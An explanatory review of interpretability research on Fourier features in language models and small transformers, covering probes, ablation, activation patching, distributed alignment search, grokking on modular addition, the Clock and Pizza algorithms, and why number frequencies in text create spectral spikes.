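# Do Fourier structure and other internal mechanisms predict what language models output, and does the link hold as models grow?

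## How language models represent numbers, and what it means to predict an output from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Training on huge amounts of text sets the network's weights. Nobody writes a rule for addition into them, but many models add well. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, gets 97% of sums of two numbers up to 100 right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how models do this by recording the values that pass between the parts of a network and looking for an algorithm that those values implement. Arithmetic suits this work because the right answer is always known and researchers can work out in advance which intermediate values a sensible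 algorithm would have to store.

Language models are known to represent numbers partly as positions on circles. The circles alone don't establish how a model adds or how well it will add, although researchers often treat them as evidence of the first and sometimes of the second.

### From text to a printed answer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or numbers. Tokenizers differ in how they treat numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that handles numbers digit by digit. To print 52, the model has to print the 5, append it to its input, and run again to print the 2.

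Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Gemma4-12B-it has 48 layers and vectors of 3,840 numbers. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), built from units called neurons, processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at each position is a running total that every later layer uses and adds to. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. The values the network computes for a particular input are its activations. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a closer match gives the token a higher score.

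### The number 17 on circles of different sizes

A Fourier feature is a direction or plane in a model's activations whose value varies as a sine or cosine of the number represented. The period, *T*, is how far you count before the feature repeats. A sine and a cosine with the same period together place the number *n* on a circle, at an angle of 360 × *n*/*T* degrees. For example, 17 is at 180 degrees on the circle of period 2, which tracks odd and even, at 144 degrees on the circle of period 5, which tracks the remainder after dividing by 5 (here 2), and at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10, which tracks the last digit.

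The neighbours of 17 show why a model might use several circles. The table gives the angles of 16, 17 and 18, and the straight-line distance from 17 to either neighbour on a circle of radius 1.

| Period | 16 | 17 | 18 | Distance to a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° | 2.00 |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 1.18 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 288° | 0.62 |
| 100 | 57.6° | 61.2° | 64.8° | 0.06 |

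A circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, so in principle it could represent them all by itself. But the points are so close together that a small error in the activations turns 17 into 16 or 18. The same error does no harm on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, where neighboring numbers are farther apart, but 17 and 27 fall on the same point on each of those circles. Together, the large circle gives the number's approximate size and the small ones determine which of the nearby candidates it is.

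This account is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is why models have small circles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work on Llama was done, offers the same explanation in a footnote and calls the matter something of an open question. Some direct evidence supports the sharpening effect. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that encode whether a number is odd or even, probability on questions about months moved away from the correct answer and towards its immediate neighbours.

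### What a Fourier spike is

To find such features without guessing at periods, researchers compute a discrete Fourier transform of the number embeddings. The version below is the one that Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use, following the 2024 paper in which Zhou and colleagues reported periodic structure in pretrained models. Write *e*(*n*) for the embedding of the number *n*, and let *N* be 1,000, for the numbers 0 to 999. Then

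$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n), \qquad \nu = \frac{k}{N}, \quad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

The values of a single embedding coordinate for the numbers 0 to 999 form a series, like hourly temperature readings. The transform multiplies this series by a wave of frequency ν and adds up the products. If the coordinate rises and falls in step with the wave, the products reinforce each other; otherwise they mostly cancel. Squaring the size of the result and summing over all coordinates gives the power at that frequency, ‖*F*<sub>ν</sub>‖². A Fourier spike at period *T* means that the power at ν = 1/*T* is visibly higher than at nearby frequencies. In language models, the spikes are usually at periods 2, 5 and 10.

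Those three spikes need not stand for three separate features. Unless it is a pure sine wave, a pattern that repeats every ten numbers can put power at frequencies 1/10, 2/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods 10, 5 and 2. A spectrum also pools all thousand numbers, so it doesn't show how far individual numbers deviate from the pattern. Fu and colleagues prove that a tall spike at period *T* does not guarantee that a linear classifier can recover a number's residue class (the numbers that share its remainder when divided by *T*).

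### Structure, computation and behaviour

A circle in the embeddings is internal structure, what later layers and later output steps do with it is downstream computation, and the model's printed answers and their accuracy on a stated task are its behaviour. Feucht and colleagues ask, "Does structure in representations imply structure in computation?" The same question applies to computation and behaviour. The embeddings might contain a period-10 circle that later layers don't use. A model might compute the right sum in its middle layers but lose it before the output, or get small sums right from memory without using the circle. A decoupling is any case in which structure, computation and behaviour don't vary together.

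Comparing representations by their shape cannot rule this out. Juan and colleagues point out that the standard similarity measures give the same score whether two representations share their directions or are rotated copies of each other, and that two representations may look alike only because both prepare the same output digits. Researchers have also needed separate measurements outside arithmetic. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) studies prompts in which a stated preference for an animal changes the probability of certain numbers. It reports four quantities separately: the behaviour, the angle between the output vectors of animal and number, the signal readable from intermediate layers, and the effect of patching.

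### Four senses of "predicts"

Someone might support the claim that period-10 structure predicts how well a model adds by showing that, among twenty models, those with cleaner circles score higher on addition. This kind of prediction, across models, has only one data point per model, and larger models may well have cleaner circles and better arithmetic for largely unrelated reasons. A measure on which every model scores near the maximum can't help predict which models add better, even if the structure is real.

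Prediction across problems means using one model's internal state on each problem to predict whether it will answer correctly. For example, if a model gets most sums right and some wrong, its internal state on 48 + 37 might show whether it will get that sum wrong. Researchers usually score such predictions by the AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

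In prediction under intervention, the experimenter changes the model's activations and predicts how the output will change. If the circles carry the sum, moving the activations from the position for 13 to the position for 14 should make the model print 14. A success is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenter chose the change and predicted the answer in advance.

One can also require any of these predictions to hold outside the tested range. A regularity found on two-digit sums may fail on three-digit sums, or when the same question is worded differently. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this for predictions across problems. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy,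 even though the task's logic stayed the same. Across five tasks, internal features that help cause the model's answer predicted wrong answers under such shifts better than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

Evidence that a mechanism predicts outputs in one sense is weak evidence that it does so in the others. A set of directions may control every answer a model gives to addition problems yet look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Conversely, an internal signal that tracks the size of the operands could help identify likely errors while playing no part in the addition.

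### Probes and ablation

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a quantity from a language model's activations. Fu and colleagues use a classifier to predict a number's residue class from its embedding. Feucht and colleagues fit two linear functions of the residual stream to the sine and cosine of 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*, which together give the sum's position on the circle of period *T*. If a probe succeeds on held-out examples, the information is present at that layer and position in a form that a linear model can extract.

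A probe can read a feature from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that feature. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in models that handle both text and images. A probe along a single direction read a feature with 0.73 accuracy, well above chance, but removing that direction had no detectable effect. A linear probe can also miss information that is present, because the network may hold it in a curved arrangement.

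Ablation means removing a component or direction and measuring how much performance drops. The crude form sets the activations to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Feucht and colleagues zeroed 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and saw accuracy on addition drop from 95% to 24%. When they instead kept those 28 and zeroed every other neuron in that layer's MLP, accuracy was still 86%. The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone, because the drop by itself would also fit a layer in which many other neurons matter just as much.

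A drop in accuracy after an ablation does not establish what the removed part did. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode the sentence's language and grammatical form as well as the landmark, and damage to any of these could spoil the answer. The altered activations may also be unlike any that occur in normal operation. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused, because some networks have backup components that become active only when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, which made an important component look less than a third as important as it was.

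### Patching

In patching, the experimenter replaces part of one run's activations with those from another run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses three runs. The model first completes a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the activations. The model then completes a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the target prompt but uses the saved source activation at one layer and position. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. For arithmetic, the source could be "6+8=" and the target "3+2=", and the experimenter would predict that the patched run prints 14.

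After the last layer, the vector at the final position completely determines the next token, so patching the whole vector must succeed, and we learn nothing from it. Patching is informative when it targets an earlier layer or only a small part of the vector.

The choice of prompts matters as much, because patching can detect only what differs between them. For example, the sums in "17+5=" and "27+5=" end in the same digit, so they have the same position on the circle of period 10. Swapping those positions would change nothing, even in a model that relied on them entirely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat every patching result as specific to the prompts used. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists this dependence on hand-made templates among the method's main shortcomings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion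 weights, found that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted could lead to different interpretations.

The direction of patching also matters. Patching activations from a run that works into one that fails shows which activations suffice to restore the behaviour. Patching from the failing run into the working one shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two directions can give different results. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't repair it, but breaking A alone ruins it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but breaking one has no visible effect. A claim that a component "causes" the answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the direction of patching.

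### Distributed alignment search and interchange accuracy

A Fourier circle takes up two directions in a space of thousands, and patching a whole vector moves everything else along with it. Subspace patching swaps only the chosen directions. Let *h* be the residual-stream vector on the original prompt, *h<sub>c</sub>* the vector on the counterfactual prompt (the source), and *R* a matrix whose *k* columns have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The patched vector is

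$$h' = h + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h).$$

The product *R*ᵀ*h* gives the *k* coordinates of *h* along the columns of *R*. The bracketed term is the difference between the two prompts in those coordinates, and multiplying it by *R* converts it back to a vector with the same number of dimensions as *h*. The part of *h* perpendicular to the columns of *R* does not change.

A toy network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why the directions need not coincide with neurons. The network outputs "true" when both of its inputs are true, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is true if their sum exceeds 1.8. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on (false, true), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (true, true). Transplanting only the first input's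 truth value from the second case into the first should make the output true. Copying the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output wrongly stays false. But along the direction (0.94, 0.34), the two cases have coordinates 0 and 1, which are the truth values of the first input. Replacing the 0 with the 1 along that direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output becomes true.

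In a real model nobody knows the right directions, so distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger and colleagues, learns them. The experimenter writes down a candidate algorithm and picks one of its variables, along with a layer, a token position and a value of *k*. The algorithm determines the target answer for each pair of prompts. With "3+4=" as the original and "6+8=" as the source, swapping the variable "second number" should produce 3 + 8 = 11, and swapping the variable "sum" should produce 14. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, with the model's weights frozen, to bring the patched model's output as close as possible to those targets. The space spanned by the learned directions is called a causal subspace.

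Interchange accuracy (in full, interchange intervention accuracy) is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Scoring details vary. Because Gemma4-12B-it outputs numbers one digit at a time, Juan and colleagues count a success only if the model generates the complete target number. By this strict count, their 22-dimensional subspaces reached between 69% and 86%, depending on the type of problem. Interchange accuracy is distinct from task accuracy. The toy network above always answers correctly but fails the interchange test if swaps are limited to single neurons.

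A high score is evidence that, on these prompts, the model can be controlled through this variable at this place. But DAS searches for directions that work, so the search itself may account for part of the score. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which perform their task only at chance level. The search did not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layers were far wider than the input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from activations to variables may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. With such maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. The score is therefore informative only because *R* is restricted to something simple. Comparisons with random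 subspaces and tests on fresh prompts help show that the simple map has found something specific.

Patching can also mislead when it changes only a single linear direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, consider a direction that is an equal mix of two others. One differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but normally has the same value on both prompts, so they call it dormant. A patch along the mixture changes the dormant direction by half the difference in the disconnected one. The output then changes as the hypothesis predicts, but through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in the MLP layers of real models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition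 of an illusion also rules out explanations everyone would want to keep, and that the reported cases are artifacts of how the experimenters trained and evaluated their subspaces. The two groups disagree about how often the problem arises and what to call it, but neither treats a successful patch as proof on its own. Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely to affect patches in the residual stream, where Feucht and colleagues and Juan and colleagues made theirs.

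## Small networks trained on modular addition, where structure and output match

The strongest case for a tight link between Fourier structure and output comes from small networks trained from scratch on modular addition, which is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network that adds modulo 113. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only one layer, 512 neurons and vectors of 128 numbers. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each number from 0 to 112 as a possible answer. Its training data contained only such sums.

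### Addition as rotation

The network puts every number on several circles. On the circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* is at angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The numbers 0 to 112 go around this circle *k* times, so the positions repeat with period 113/*k*.

The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*. The attention step and the MLP then combine them by the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

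$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

These two values are the position of the sum on the circle. The output weights use them to score every candidate answer *c*:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

For a given *c*, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are constants, so the network can compute the score as a fixed weighted sum of the two values it already has. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which happens exactly when *c* is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment because a full turn leads back to the same point.

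The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7. At frequency 1, each step is then 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network would add 257.1 and 205.7 degrees to get 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The candidate answers score as follows:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
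| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Modulo 113, the neighbours are only 3.2 degrees away and score 0.9985, so the margin shrinks to about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency doesn't widen the margin because 113 is prime, so every frequency spreads the numbers over the same 113 evenly spaced points and only changes their order. At frequency 14, for example, the closest answers are 8 above and 8 below the right one instead of 1, but they still score about 0.0015 lower.

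Adding the scores from several circles widens the margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 above and 16 below the right one, would score 2.59. The margin would therefore be about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 on a single circle.

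### Keeping the key frequencies, or removing them

This network's embeddings have noticeable power at six frequencies, but only five play a significant part in later layers. So even in this cleanest case, counting the frequencies in the embeddings slightly overestimates how many the network uses.

Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the network's intermediate values match the algorithm. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each of the five key frequencies. Along each direction, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) or sin *w*(*a* + *b*) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, across all pairs of inputs and all candidates. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in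 the neuron's activation.

A good fit is only a correlation, so the researchers also ran ablations. They measured the effect by the loss, a penalty that is near zero when the network gives almost all the probability to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Output scores reduced to the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
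| MLP activations reduced to the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| The ten directions removed from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

The first three losses all mean nearly perfect answers, so the slight improvements among them matter less than the jump to 5.27, a worse loss than guessing would give. The ten directions are enough for the task, and the network cannot do it without them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for networks with more layers, other prime moduli and other amounts of training data.

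### Grokking: the structure forms before the accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking."

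Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for signs of it earlier in training. For each stage, they computed the loss using only the key frequencies (restricted loss) and the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed (excluded loss). If a network has only memorized its training pairs, removing a few frequencies should hardly change its loss on them.

Until epoch 1,400, the network memorized and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the circles even for pairs it had memorized. Its ordinary loss on both training and test pairs stayed flat. Test performance improved abruptly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, during a cleanup in which weight decay (a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero) removed what was left of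 the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which obscures the general solution until cleanup is well under way.

The internal measures therefore moved thousands of epochs before test accuracy did, which is the best example in this literature of structure changing before behaviour. But nobody could have used them to forecast the change at the time, because computing them requires the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also note that they cannot predict when the jump in test accuracy will come. For about 8,000 epochs, the Fourier mechanism grew while test accuracy stayed poor, so someone who inferred good generalization from the network's structure at epoch 9,000 would have been wrong about its answers at that point.

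*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) attributes grokking to Fourier recoding along a path through several components. It tested whether the MLP memorizes first and attention then takes over, and found no such handover. Other papers address why training produces circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that Fourier features could be a good way to do modular addition, but that this doesn't mean training has to find them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

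### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can have circular embeddings without using the rotation algorithm, so a spectrum alone is not enough to identify the computation. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and compared two in detail. Model B is a standard transformer and uses the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. Model A has constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the numbers are. The Clock has to multiply cos *wa* by cos *wb*, and a standard transformer can use attention for this. In Model A, attention can only add the two embeddings. Model A still solves the task perfectly, and its embeddings also form circles.

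In the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Modulo 7, for example, the pairs 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2, and their midpoints lie on the line that crosses the circle at 51.4 and 231.4 degrees. The areas closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

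To do this, it doubles the midpoint's angle, so that the two ends of a line coincide. One way is to use the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. An absolute value is easy to build from the network's neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. Here is the score of the right answer for the four pairs above.

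| Pair (modulo 7) | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and all candidate answers score close to zero. To add such pairs correctly, a Pizza network needs other circles on which the two numbers are closer together.

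Zhong and colleagues derived two tests from these formulas. The first, distance irrelevance, measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*. It averages this spread across all the differences and divides the average by the spread over all pairs. If *a* − *b* accounts for all the variation, the result is 0. The result is typically below 0.4 for Pizza networks and above 0.4 for Clock networks. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

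The second test, gradient symmetricity, measures how a small change in each embedding would affect an output score. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing each embedding depends on the other, so the two effects usually differ. The test takes the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The average was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B. When the two tests conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as decisive for identifying a Pizza and use gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

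They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the operands, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B also made errors with a single circle, but they did not depend on the difference. With three circles, Model A got 91.4% right and Model B 100%. So although the intact networks give the same answers, the algorithm determines which answers go wrong when circles are removed.

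When Model A was left with a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its output scores, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. In other studies, too, a formula that explains three quarters of the variance may describe an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

Model A's embeddings contain three more circles, which place numbers that are opposite each other in the first three circles side by side. On their own, these additional circles gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues report that they play no significant role in the final predictions, and conjecture that they compensated for the weaknesses of the first three early in training and remained visible after the network had largely stopped using them. They would appear as spikes in the spectrum, like the sixth frequency in the network modulo 113.

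### Width and attention decide which algorithm appears

To find out what favours each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and ordinary attention, and varied the network's width from 32 to 512. Networks with more ordinary attention learned Clocks and those with less learned Pizzas, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards more ordinary attention, so a wide network can learn a Pizza where a narrower one with the same attention mix learns a Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width does more for the linear layers than for attention, whose weights remain single numbers. All the networks in this comparison had circular embeddings and 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so neither property could show which algorithm a network had learned.

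Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future study. The criterion is strict because it requires each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to be almost a pure wave, so a network whose main directions mix two frequencies fails it. Some of the non-circular networks may therefore have Fourier features without a clean circle.

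How much the difference between Clock and Pizza matters depends on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) locates the difference in what happens to the embeddings after attention, where a Pizza adds them and a Clock needs products of their components. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders under several divisors. These positions are compatible. The distinction isn't needed to predict whether an intact network will add correctly, but it is needed to predict which sums fail when a circle is missing.

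### Two languages in one network

Several studies from 2026 extend this work to harder versions of the task. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial "languages", which have separate tokens for the numbers but share the rest of the network. They compared five combinations of tasks, training 20 networks on each.

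In every network, they found the five frequencies with the most power in the MLP's activations, counting only patterns that depend on the sum (or, for subtraction, the difference). They then ran the model with only those components and the mean, and again with only those components removed.

| Training tasks | Accuracy with only the five components | Accuracy lost without them | Runs needed for 20 networks |
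|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.992 | 20 |
| Addition, twice | 1.000 | 0.994 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.996 | 51 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.992 | 0.993 | 21 |
| Addition and maximum | 0.941 | 0.987 | 72 |

The accuracies are averages over 20 networks. The last row refers to the addition task because the larger of two numbers is not a function of their sum or difference. The results give the findings of Nanda and colleagues much broader support, since every removal across 100 networks lowered accuracy by at least 0.961.

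The last column shows a limit of this evidence. Riemenschneider and Frank analyzed only networks with at least 98% accuracy on every task in both languages, and discarded 31 runs on subtraction and 52 on addition with maximum. This suited their aim of comparing networks that had mastered the tasks, but it leaves unknown whether networks that fail also have the structure. Testing whether Fourier structure predicts success across networks would require looking for it in the discarded runs as well.

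Riemenschneider and Frank also found that the two languages can share structure but use it to represent answers differently. In networks trained only on addition, the answers in both languages occupied nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspace computed from one language reduced accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. But when they gave the network a sum in one language and read the answer from the other language's output tokens, it was correct only 1.1% of the time, barely above chance.

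The reason is that addition doesn't determine which number is which. If we double every number modulo 7, the true equation 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true. Modulo 113, 12,656 relabelings keep every sum correct, and the training data doesn't force the two languages to use the same one. Finding the larger of two numbers depends on their ordinary order, so adding that task rules out all but one relabeling. In networks trained on both tasks, the directions for corresponding answers became much more similar (an average cosine of 0.84, up from 0.02).

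This alignment predicted behaviour on a new task. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier in one language to recognize sums equal to 1 and tested it in the other. It scored 49%, which is chance level, on networks trained only on addition and 77% on those that had also learned the maximum. Both groups of networks had the shared subspace, so its presence alone could not have predicted the difference.

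### Multiplication modulo a composite number

Multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition, because every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number and multiplying powers adds their exponents. This doesn't work modulo a composite number. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11.

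Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication can be undone, so Fourier features can work locally. For the five larger classes, a few frequencies accounted for 94% to 99% of the power in the embeddings. Finding this pattern required reordering the numbers within each class. A Fourier transform over the numbers in their usual order could easily miss it, so a lack of spikes there doesn't show that a network lacks Fourier structure.

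They propose that the network first determines the class of the product, then scores the candidates within that class by a local version of the cosine rule. Their formula explains between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance in the output scores, depending on the class, and fits the largest class worst. They describe their evidence as "only correlational" and plan ablations and patching as future work. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in a network that used a different algorithm, the Pizza. The tasks and fits differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a fit near 71% is too weak to single out one algorithm.

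### Addition with assigned variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trains a two-layer transformer to combine addition modulo 59 with variable lookup. Given a sequence such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", the model has to look up *b* before it can add. Attention fetches the two numbers, and the MLP in the second layer adds them, whether they came from variables or appeared directly in the sum. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this addition circuit and ran it on all pairs of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. The inputs to its neurons follow the expected waves. The full network was also over 99% accurate both on sums and on variable positions that were left out of the training data.

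The network had a working addition mechanism while it was still getting some sums wrong. It first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 training steps, and around step 5,300 it rapidly improved at looking up variables. But until about step 14,500, it failed completely on some sums with the variable *b* in a position that never occurred in training. The addition circuit was intact throughout, but attention was not delivering the right number to it. Exoo and colleagues analyzed mainly one training run. A second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times, and a different variable caused the late errors.

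### What makes these cases favourable

Modular addition is periodic. Modulo 113, the numbers 4 and 117 are the same, so a score that repeats every 113 steps fits the task exactly. In ordinary addition, 60 + 57 must be 117 and not 4, so a network also needs some way to represent size. Fourier structure is also less dependable in ordinary addition, even in small networks. When these are trained from scratch with single-token numbers, the structure depends on the random seed.

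These networks also do little besides arithmetic, and weight decay removes much of what the arithmetic doesn't need. A language model also uses number tokens for dates, prices and page numbers, so its embeddings may contain a circle for reasons unrelated to addition. The text around a sum can also affect how the model processes it.

Nanda and colleagues' network was small enough for them to test their ablations on all 12,769 possible inputs and compute exact Fourier transforms of the outputs. They still needed a great deal of manual work to analyze one layer, and they expect larger models to use more circuits for harder tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of periodic features in an image-generating network, which also grokked. This shows that the features are not unique to transformers that predict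 tokens, though the task was again modular addition.

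## When a Fourier spike carries usable information about a number

A spike in a language model's number embeddings may reflect regularities in the training text that are unrelated to arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included five transformers, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and four language models with other designs, such as Mamba. The spikes also appeared in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector and do no further computation.

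Fu and colleagues then ran a test without a model. They counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training corpus and took the Fourier transform of the counts, which showed the same three spikes.

### Round numbers produce spikes by themselves

People use round numbers more often than other numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers from a 100-million-word collection of British English. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. After accounting for the greater frequency of small numbers and the extra popularity of numbers like 200 and 250, their statistical model estimates that multiples of ten are about twelve times as frequent as comparable numbers. Being a multiple of five makes almost no difference by itself. Dorogovtsev, Mendes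 and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, counted the web pages containing each number up to 100,000 and found regularly spaced peaks. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that a number's frequency depends on its roundness in Dutch, English, German and French.

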